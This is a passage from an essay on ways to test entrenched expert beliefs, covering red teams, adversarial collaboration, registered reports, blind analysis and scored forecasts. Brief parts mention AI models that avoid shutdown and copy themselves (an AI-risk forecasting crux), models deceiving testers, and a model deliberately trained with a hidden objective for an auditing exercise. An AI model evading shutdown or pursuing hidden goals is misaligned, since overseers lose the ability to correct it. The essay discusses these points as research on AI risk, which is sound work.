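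The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) traces the mistake through the review records. Six experts read the first draft of the section and none objected. On the second draft, one reviewer pointed out that one sentence had the glaciers vanishing by 2035 and the next had 100,000 square kilometres remaining. The authors wrote, "Missed to clarify this one". Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University cited research showing that some glaciers in the region were growing. The authors replied that they could not get hold of it and would consider it for the final version, but they left the text unchanged.

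The IPCC had editors to make sure that authors answered reviewers' comments, but authors made the final decisions about their chapters. The scientists in charge of each volume also chose its editors, so the editors were not fully independent. Reviewers sent about 90,000 comments on the whole assessment, which was far too many to read. The council recommended that the editors pick out the most serious objections and that authors answer those in detail. It also found that authors had expressed high confidence in claims with little evidence, sometimes by making the claims too vague to refute.

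The IPCC then revised its review procedures and its guidance on describing uncertainty. It adopted a procedure for correcting errors and a conflict-of-interest policy, and limited its leaders to one term in each office. It refused to elect an executive director. It set up an executive committee but filled it with its own officers instead of including the three independent members the council had recommended. No one has measured how much these reforms reduced errors.

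The council's review was more independent than its origins might suggest. The IPCC's chairman had jointly requested it, and the UN Environment Programme, one of the panel's parent bodies, paid for much of it. But the committee published its findings, invited public comments and heard from critics, including John Christy, an Alabama climate scientist who thinks most of his colleagues exaggerate the danger. It also recommended changes that the panel's leaders didn't want. But the committee had an easier task than Team B, because it reviewed procedures and did not have to decide how fast the world would warm.

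### Britain's preparations for a pandemic

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024) blames British failures partly on groupthink, which it defines as the tendency of people in a group to think about the same things in the same way. Officials, experts and ministers had agreed that Britain was well prepared, and that preparing for influenza would be enough for any pandemic. They had also given little thought to whether measures such as lockdowns would work. A 2019 international index encouraged the belief that Britain was well prepared by ranking it second in the world for health security.

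Many witnesses blamed groupthink, though two rejected the idea, including Jenny Harries, who led the UK Health Security Agency. The Inquiry concedes that "groupthink" only describes an outcome, so the term doesn't explain why everyone agreed. Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because in June 2003, after a coronavirus had caused the SARS epidemic, an exercise in England and Wales had shown the importance of contact tracing, quarantine and protective equipment. As with the glaciers, people had raised the right points, but nobody with the power to act had to respond.

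The Inquiry recommended that all four governments in the UK use red teams to "scrutinise and challenge the principles, evidence, policies and advice" on preparing for major emergencies. It said the teams should draw members from outside government and the civil service, mix specialists with people who simply reason well, and present their views directly to ministers. Some existing advisory groups already resembled red teams, but members of at least one had little say in what they examined, which would make it harder for them to tell officials when they were asking the wrong question.

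In January 2025 the UK government agreed that red teams are effective and promised to strengthen its own. Markson (2025) reported in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* that it did not mention bringing in outside teams. In a statement published by Parallel Parliament (2025), a minister also promised more training in red teaming and eight groups of expert advisers to combat groupthink. These groups might provide some of the independence the Covid Inquiry wanted, depending on who chooses their questions. In its *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* response, the Scottish Government accepted the principle of scrutiny from outside the civil service.

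The Inquiry had little evidence that red teams would have changed Britain's plans. It relied on witnesses' opinions and military guidance, and it already knew which assumptions had turned out to be wrong. A red team in 2018 might have asked why Britain was preparing only for influenza, or spent its time on something that never happened.

### The Climate Working Group

In 2017 the physicist Steven Koonin proposed a red-team exercise for climate science in *The Wall Street Journal*. One team would criticize an official assessment, another would defend it, and the two would exchange replies in public while a commission moderated. In 2025 he joined a group that carried out only the critics' part of this plan.

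Chris Wright, the US energy secretary and a former oil and gas executive, chose all five members of the Climate Working Group. They were Koonin, Christy, Judith Curry, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer, all well known for doubting mainstream views on the danger of climate change. In their July 2025 report, they accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argued that many climate models overestimate warming, that most kinds of extreme weather in the United States show no long-term trend, and that aggressive cuts in emissions could do more harm than good. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited the report when it proposed to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which was the legal basis for limiting emissions from cars.

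More than 85 scientists, organized by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, replied within about five weeks in a document of more than 400 pages. They accused the group of choosing evidence selectively and misrepresenting studies. Zeke Hausfather objected to its use of a chart from his paper on old climate projections, which showed that early modellers had expected carbon dioxide to build up faster than it did. The group left out the paper's main result, that most of the models had predicted warming well. In September the US National Academies concluded that the 2009 finding "was accurate, has stood the test of time", and that the evidence for it was now even stronger.

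The members replied that they had wanted to draw attention to evidence they thought official assessments neglected, not to write a balanced survey, and that they had published a draft and invited comments. They also said that they had accepted the job on condition that nobody in the government would edit their work, and that the department had kept its promise. This is only a partial defence, because Wright already knew the views of everyone he had asked to write the report and so didn't need to edit it.

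Two environmental groups sued, and in September Wright disbanded the working group before it had officially answered the comments. Its members said they would continue on their own. In January 2026 federal judge William Young ruled that the department had broken a 1972 law on advisory committees, which requires balanced membership, open meetings and public records. The department had argued that the law didn't apply because the group was only exchanging information with an official. The ruling was about how the department had set up and run the group, and did not settle any scientific question. When the EPA repealed its finding in February, it said it had not relied on the group's report.

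### What makes a red team useful

The experiments support using critics who really disagree, and the members of Team B and the Climate Working Group certainly did. But in the experiments, a single dissenter joined a group that then made its own decision. In both of these cases, an official or board that wanted a particular kind of criticism helped choose a whole team of dissenters, and that team wrote the conclusion.

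An outsider learns little from an objection if the critic would have objected anyway. For example, if critics chosen for their hostility objected to 95% of bad estimates and 90% of good ones, their objection would hardly change the odds that an estimate is bad. Their specific arguments may still be valuable, because other people can check them. Moynihan was therefore right that a one-sided team can be useful, provided that somebody impartial weighs its criticisms against the reply. A team that delivers the verdict itself needs balanced membership. Experiments support including real dissenters, but the case for balance rests on Team B and the Climate Working Group.

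A red team must be independent of both its sponsor and the people it criticizes. AI safety is a close-knit field, so a reviewer may want her next grant from the people whose work she is examining. A sponsor can pay for a review without corrupting it, as the InterAcademy Council showed, but it shouldn't choose the members for their opinions or restrict their questions. No experiment in this literature tests that kind of independence.

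Critics also need to see the evidence. The technical teams of 1976 could improve the official estimates because they had access to secret data. Most physicists who might have doubted the X-ray laser never saw the test results. When critics publish their findings, others can check them, as Hausfather did with the chart. Secrecy makes publication difficult, but a government or company can release a summary that both the critics and the authors accept, which would be better than a leak from one side. The evidence that access and publication help comes only from cases like these, most of which are famous because they were politically controversial.

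Authors must also be required to answer objections, as the glacier error shows most clearly. Tetlock's experiments offer some indirect support, since having to justify a judgement helped only people who knew in advance that they would have to. If this applies to research, an organization should announce the red team before the work begins. The Inquiry similarly hoped that officials would think more carefully if they might later have to defend their decisions to a red team. But authors can't reply at length to 90,000 comments, so someone independent should choose the objections that matter most. The authors should then either change the estimate or explain in writing why they didn't, a standard that the reply "Missed to clarify this one" would not have met.

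## Adversarial collaboration and rules fixed in advance

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers and their critics design a test together and say beforehand what each result would mean, which makes it harder for the losing side to blame the experiment. A red team starts later, criticizing an estimate after its authors have committed themselves to it.

### A dispute about Linda

*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) explains how to run an adversarial collaboration and tries one on a dispute about the Linda problem. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described Linda to people as a former philosophy student who cared deeply about discrimination. Most people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

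Ralph Hertwig attributed people's mistakes to the way the question was asked. He thought they would make fewer if experimenters asked how many of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers, instead of asking for a probability. He also suspected that some people took "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group, as in "friends and colleagues".

The two sides first had to find a disagreement that an experiment could settle. Hertwig proposed replacing "and" with "and are" or "who are", and predicted that both wordings would remove the ambiguity. Kahneman agreed about "who are" but not about "and are". They recorded these predictions, then ran the experiments with Barbara Mellers as arbiter.

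Asking about numbers of women did not by itself get rid of the mistake, whatever the wording. But when the researchers removed the filler items from the questionnaire, the mistake disappeared with both of Hertwig's wordings. Each side could claim some support, and they published one article in which they agreed on the results but interpreted them differently.

The article ends with a protocol for other researchers. Both sides should look for results that would change their minds, and the arbiter should write down in advance how each side would explain an unwelcome result. They should expect the first experiment to be inconclusive and let each side propose another, because people often think of objections to an experiment only after they dislike its result. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with one side if the other withdraws. If the two sides still disagree, each writes its own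 discussion, with the length agreed in advance.

The three thought they had invented the method, but acknowledged in an erratum four months later that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had used it before them. In the 1980s Latham and Erez had disagreed about whether people work harder towards goals they have helped to set. With Locke as go-between, they found that much of the difference came from their instructions. Erez had simply told people their goals, while Latham had explained the reasons for them.

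The Linda dispute has not ended as neatly, which shows that rivals can agree on a test and still get a result that does not last. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated the 2001 experiment with 1,032 people, and FORRT, which keeps an online atlas of replications, records a mixed outcome. People still made the mistake about Linda, and nothing suggested that ambiguous wording was to blame, but they did not make it about a second character, James.

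### How often adversaries change their minds

Isch, Tetlock and Clark questioned 29 researchers from 13 adversarial collaborations for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025). About 34% said someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said no one's had, and 41% said it was complicated. One participant said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider".

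No one said that the results had favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents had not changed their minds enough. That looks like motivated reasoning, since some people should lose in a fair series of contests. But the results of many projects were mixed, and one arbiter thought they tended to show that both sides had exaggerated beforehand, in which case neither side should have conceded.

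The sample makes it hard to choose between these explanations. Isch and colleagues wrote to 87 people from 18 projects, and everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a collaboration. They knew of one project that had broken down, but none of its members answered. Researchers who suspect that their theory is weak may also refuse to collaborate. Clark and Tetlock advocate the method but openly acknowledge these limits.

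Most participants rated the joint work above their other research, and none rated it below. Of the 29, 27 would do it again. They also found it harder than ordinary research, mainly because they had to agree on every measurement before starting. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues tried using language models for part of this work, having them organize the two sides' arguments and propose experiments.

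### Two theories of consciousness

One of the most ambitious adversarial collaborations concerned what makes a brain state conscious. According to global workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the front of the brain is essential to this process. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how richly the parts of a system affect one another, and its supporters expect to find the basis of consciousness mainly at the back of the brain.

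The Cogitate consortium worked out rival predictions with leading supporters of both theories and published them in advance. Researchers committed to neither theory then recorded brain activity in 256 people as they looked at faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. If integrated information theory was right, areas at the back of the brain should have stayed active, and in step with one another, for as long as the picture was visible. If workspace theory was right, the front of the brain should have responded when the picture appeared and again when it vanished.

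The results, published in *Nature* in April 2025, contradicted predictions from both sides. Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture, but areas there did not stay synchronized. The front of the brain held some information about what people were seeing, but it generally did not respond when the picture vanished.

Neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory emphasized the lasting activity at the back of the brain. Their opponents objected that other theories could explain this equally well and that the experiment had not tested integrated information theory's core mathematics. A workspace theorist can also reply that people may hardly have noticed the pictures vanishing. In September 2023, after the consortium announced its first results, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience, partly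 in protest against news reports that presented it as a leading theory.

One of its supporters, Christof Koch, did concede a bet in June 2023, at the meeting where Cogitate presented its first results. In 1998 he had bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that scientists would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. The bet had a deadline and could be lost outright, while a theory with many parts can survive the failure of any one prediction. But because the consortium published the predictions in advance, outsiders can see which ones failed, and they may learn more from such a project than the adversaries do.

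### Sceptics and worriers about AI

The adversarial collaboration closest to the question of world-critical beliefs was about AI. Experts and superforecasters barely influenced each other in the 2022 tournament, and some readers suspected that they had not spent enough time on the arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this second attempt, and a journal version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

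The eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, paid for the project, and its staff recommended many of the concerned participants.

Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organizers defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

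The participants argued on a private forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six gave a reason from outside the debate. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously than these participants had expected.

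At the end, the organizers asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, and both groups accurately summarized the other's case. Misunderstanding therefore does not explain why the gap stayed so wide.

### How to score a crux

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would have an answer by 2030. They then tested the most promising ones by asking each participant how likely each event was and what they would think about the risk of catastrophe if that event happened.

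The best crux for bringing the two sides together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory.

Yael, as the study calls one of the concerned participants, put the chance of existential catastrophe at 22.9%. She thought METR was 31.5% likely to reach this conclusion. If it did, she would raise her estimate to 30.5%, and if not, she would lower it to 19.4%. So she expected either a rise of 7.6 percentage points or a fall of 3.5. Weighting each by its probability gives the average size of the change:

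0.315 × 7.6 + 0.685 × 3.5 = 4.8 points.

The two terms are equal, at 2.4 each, because a rational person cannot predict the direction of her next change of mind. She therefore expects a good crux to change her view a lot, but does not know which way.

The answer to the same question would barely change the forecast of Blake, a sceptic who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.20%. He would go to 0.22% if METR found these abilities and 0.196% if it didn't, an average change of less than 0.01 percentage points. However, Rosenberg and colleagues score cruxes on a logarithmic scale, because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

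A second score measures whether a question would bring two people closer together. Yael and Blake started 22.7 points apart. They would be 30.3 points apart if METR found the abilities and 19.2 if it didn't. Blake put the chance of a positive finding at 15%, and combining his odds with Yael's gives about 22%. At 22%, the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points. The best crux in the study would narrow the gap by only about one point on average. The study's logarithmic measure also shows a small reduction, about 5%.

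Even this small reduction depends on whose probabilities we use. The expected gap is still 22.7 points with Yael's 31.5% probability of the alarming discovery, but it shrinks to 20.9 with Blake's 15%. Blake thinks the discovery is less likely, so he expects events to move Yael closer to his view, while Yael doesn't expect this. Two people can therefore agree that a question is a crux but disagree about whether answering it will narrow the gap between them.

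These scores are only as reliable as the conditional forecasts behind them. One question was about two incidents in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people. The concerned participants' median estimate of existential catastrophe after such incidents was 37% when they had ten minutes to think and 17% when they had an hour. The second figure was lower than their estimate without any incidents. Some may have decided that early disasters would frighten governments into acting.

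### Why views barely converged

The sceptics could not have expected to change their minds much by 2030. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can consistently see at most a 10% chance that their estimate will later be above 1%, because otherwise it should already be higher. Also, few events by 2030 can reveal much about what AI will do in the 2080s.

Some commonly debated questions turned out to be poor cruxes. The median participant in each group would not change their estimate if American economic growth sped up or the government made companies test AI before releasing it. Both groups also thought AI was unlikely to solve novel mathematical problems by 2030; one gave it a 10% chance and the other 20%. AI has since solved many, but by the groups' own estimates this should hardly affect their disagreement about catastrophe. The concerned group's median estimate was 20% if AI solved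 such problems and about 24% if it didn't, and the sceptics' was close to 0.1% either way.

Among the questions that would be answered by 2030, each group's best crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers (people who study how to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend) halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. The sceptics would give more weight to superforecasters becoming worried. Relying on people whose reasoning you trust can be sensible, since a change in their views is a sign of new evidence. But if each group trusts only its own experts, neither can easily learn from the other's.

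The groups also started from different assumptions about what needs explaining. Many sceptics thought extinction would require a long series of things to go wrong, while many in the concerned group thought survival would require a long series of things to go right. If catastrophe requires five independent failures, each with a 30% chance, its probability is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If survival instead requires five independent successes, each with a 90% chance, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Both calculations can mislead, because the steps are rarely independent and because someone can keep adding steps until the answer looks right.

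The sceptics took AI seriously. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at almost all economically useful thinking by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years, against the concerned group's 40%. The two groups disagreed most about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

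Ryan Greenblatt, a reader of the institute's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, reasonably objected to the focus on extinction. He wrote that he roughly agreed with the concerned group about extremely bad outcomes but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely. The study's definition of existential catastrophe excludes a future in which AI takes control and most people survive, so someone with his views could appear partly sceptical because of the wording.

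None of this shows that the concerned group was especially entrenched. Measured in odds, its median estimate fell by a quarter, from 1:3 to 1:4, while the sceptics' rose by a fifth. So the people who had made AI risk their subject moved at least as far as the sceptics, though partly because of the news. The debate also produced few new facts, so neither group had much reason to change its mind. The organizers did not ask participants how important they thought their own work was, so the study cannot link any stubbornness to a sense of mission.

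### Registered reports

Adversaries can keep each other from choosing a method that favors their own view. Researchers who have no adversary can commit to a method before they see any results. In a registered report, they send a journal their hypothesis, methods and planned analysis before collecting data. Reviewers criticize the plan, and the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan. The authors can still explore the data in other ways but must label those analyses as exploratory.

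The promise stops authors from trying several analyses and reporting the one they like, which is what Borjas and Breznau's critics suspected in the dispute over immigration research. It also stops journals from turning down a study because it found nothing.

In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

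A 96% rate of supported hypotheses is implausibly high. Suppose studies detect a real effect 90% of the time and wrongly report one 5% of the time when there is none. Even if every hypothesis were true, only 90% of studies would support their hypotheses. A 44% rate would result if about 46% of the hypotheses were true, since 0.46 × 0.9 + 0.54 × 0.05 ≈ 0.44.

The comparison exaggerates the effect of registration if researchers choose registered reports when they doubt a hypothesis. Many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, often because someone suspected that the original was wrong. But even among the reports that tested new ideas, only about half supported the hypothesis.

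A group that shares an assumption can submit a registered report whose test could never count against that assumption, and reviewers from the same field may not notice. Adversaries who write the plan together are more likely to notice. Isch and colleagues recommend combining registered reports with adversarial collaboration for a different reason: journals that want striking results might otherwise reject the nuanced findings that such collaborations tend to produce.

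### Blind analysis

Physicists often use a different safeguard against looking for errors only when a result seems wrong. In a blind analysis, they hide the result from themselves until they have finished checking for errors. For example, a computer might add the same secret number to every measurement. The analysts can still see how widely the measurements scatter and whether an instrument has drifted, but they cannot tell whether the result matches the accepted value. Once they agree the analysis is finished, they subtract the secret number and publish what they get.

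In the early 1930s, Frank Dunnington kept himself from knowing his result until he had finished the rest of his analysis. He was measuring the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, and the result depended on an angle inside the apparatus. He asked his machinist to make the angle close to 340 degrees but not exactly that, and he measured it only at the end. The same method could have helped the physicists who measured the speed of light that decade, who may have stopped checking for errors once their results agreed.

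The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, near Chicago, measured how fast muons, heavier relatives of the electron, wobble in a magnetic field. To blind the analysis, two people outside the team set the experiment's clock slightly off its normal rate and kept the true rate secret. When the team learned the true rate in February 2021, the measurement agreed with an earlier one from Brookhaven National Laboratory and differed from the theoretical prediction, which raised hopes of unknown particles. In 2025 theorists revised the prediction, and the difference largely disappeared. Blinding had protected the measurement from the physicists' hopes, but it didn't cover the theoretical calculation they compared it with.

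Blind analysis also cannot correct a faulty instrument. Tests of the X-ray laser exaggerated its brightness because the instrument's mirrors glowed, so analysts working blind would have reached the same wrong answer.

Blinding takes little effort, so other fields could adopt it. One arbiter told Isch and colleagues that she had analysed an adversarial collaboration's data without knowing which experimental condition was which. AI safety researchers could judge transcripts for signs of deception without knowing which model or company produced them.

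### Scored forecasts

Public forecasts with scores address vagueness and exaggeration. Ehrlich could say afterwards that his famine scenarios had not been predictions, but nobody can say that about "30% by 31 December". The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose someone believes an event has probability p but reports q. Her expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

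Only the last term depends on what she reports, and it is smallest when she reports what she believes. If she thinks an event has a 3% chance but says 20% to alarm people, her expected score doubles from 0.029 to 0.058 (lower is better).

The rule gives much less protection when the probabilities are tiny. An engineer who thinks a dam has a 0.2% chance of collapse but reports 2% worsens her expected score by only about 0.0003, although she has exaggerated the danger tenfold. If she did this for a thousand dams, people would notice, because about two would collapse rather than the twenty she predicted. With only ten dams, probably none would collapse and her record would look fine.

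A forecaster can also make her record look better by picking easy questions, so someone else should choose them. The questions should include events that would count against her view of the world as well as events that would confirm it.

### When the event happens once or never

Scoring cannot test forecasts of a catastrophe that would end civilization. Suppose the concerned group's 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 is spread evenly over the 77 years from 2023. The risk is then about 0.3% a year, so the group would put the chance of reaching 2030 safely at 98%. The sceptics would put it at almost 100%. If the world does reach 2030 safely, the Bayes factor in the sceptics' favour is only about 1.02.

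Registered reports and blind analysis cannot test such forecasts either, because there are no data on the event to collect or hide. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers can identify where they disagree but cannot run the experiment that would settle it. All these methods can still test the parts of the argument that concern more frequent events. Scientists can measure how high the smoke from a large fire rises without a nuclear war, and AI researchers can count how often a model deceives its testers.

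Researchers can also fake the event. In September 2010, physicists searching for gravitational waves, which nobody had ever detected, saw what looked like one. They knew that a few colleagues were authorized to plant false signals, but not whether this was one. They spent six months analysing it and drafted a paper before the organizers revealed in March 2011 that it was fake. The exercise showed that the team could recognize a kind of signal it had never seen, and the first real one arrived in 2015. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover what it was, and three did. Such drills test whether people would notice a danger, but don't measure how likely it is.

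Conditional forecasts could also reveal entrenchment even if no catastrophe occurs. Yael says she will lower her estimate to 19.4% if nobody has found the abilities METR is looking for by the end of 2030. If nobody has and she still says 23%, she will have changed her mind less than she said she would. A single case would prove little, because she will have learned many other things by then. But if most participants moved less than they had said they would, whether the results called for higher or lower estimates, that would be good evidence of entrenchment by their own standards.

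The only comparison of this kind so far suggests the opposite. Concerned participants generally said new AI policies would change their estimates very little, but three of them lowered their estimates during the project because governments and the public had begun to respond.
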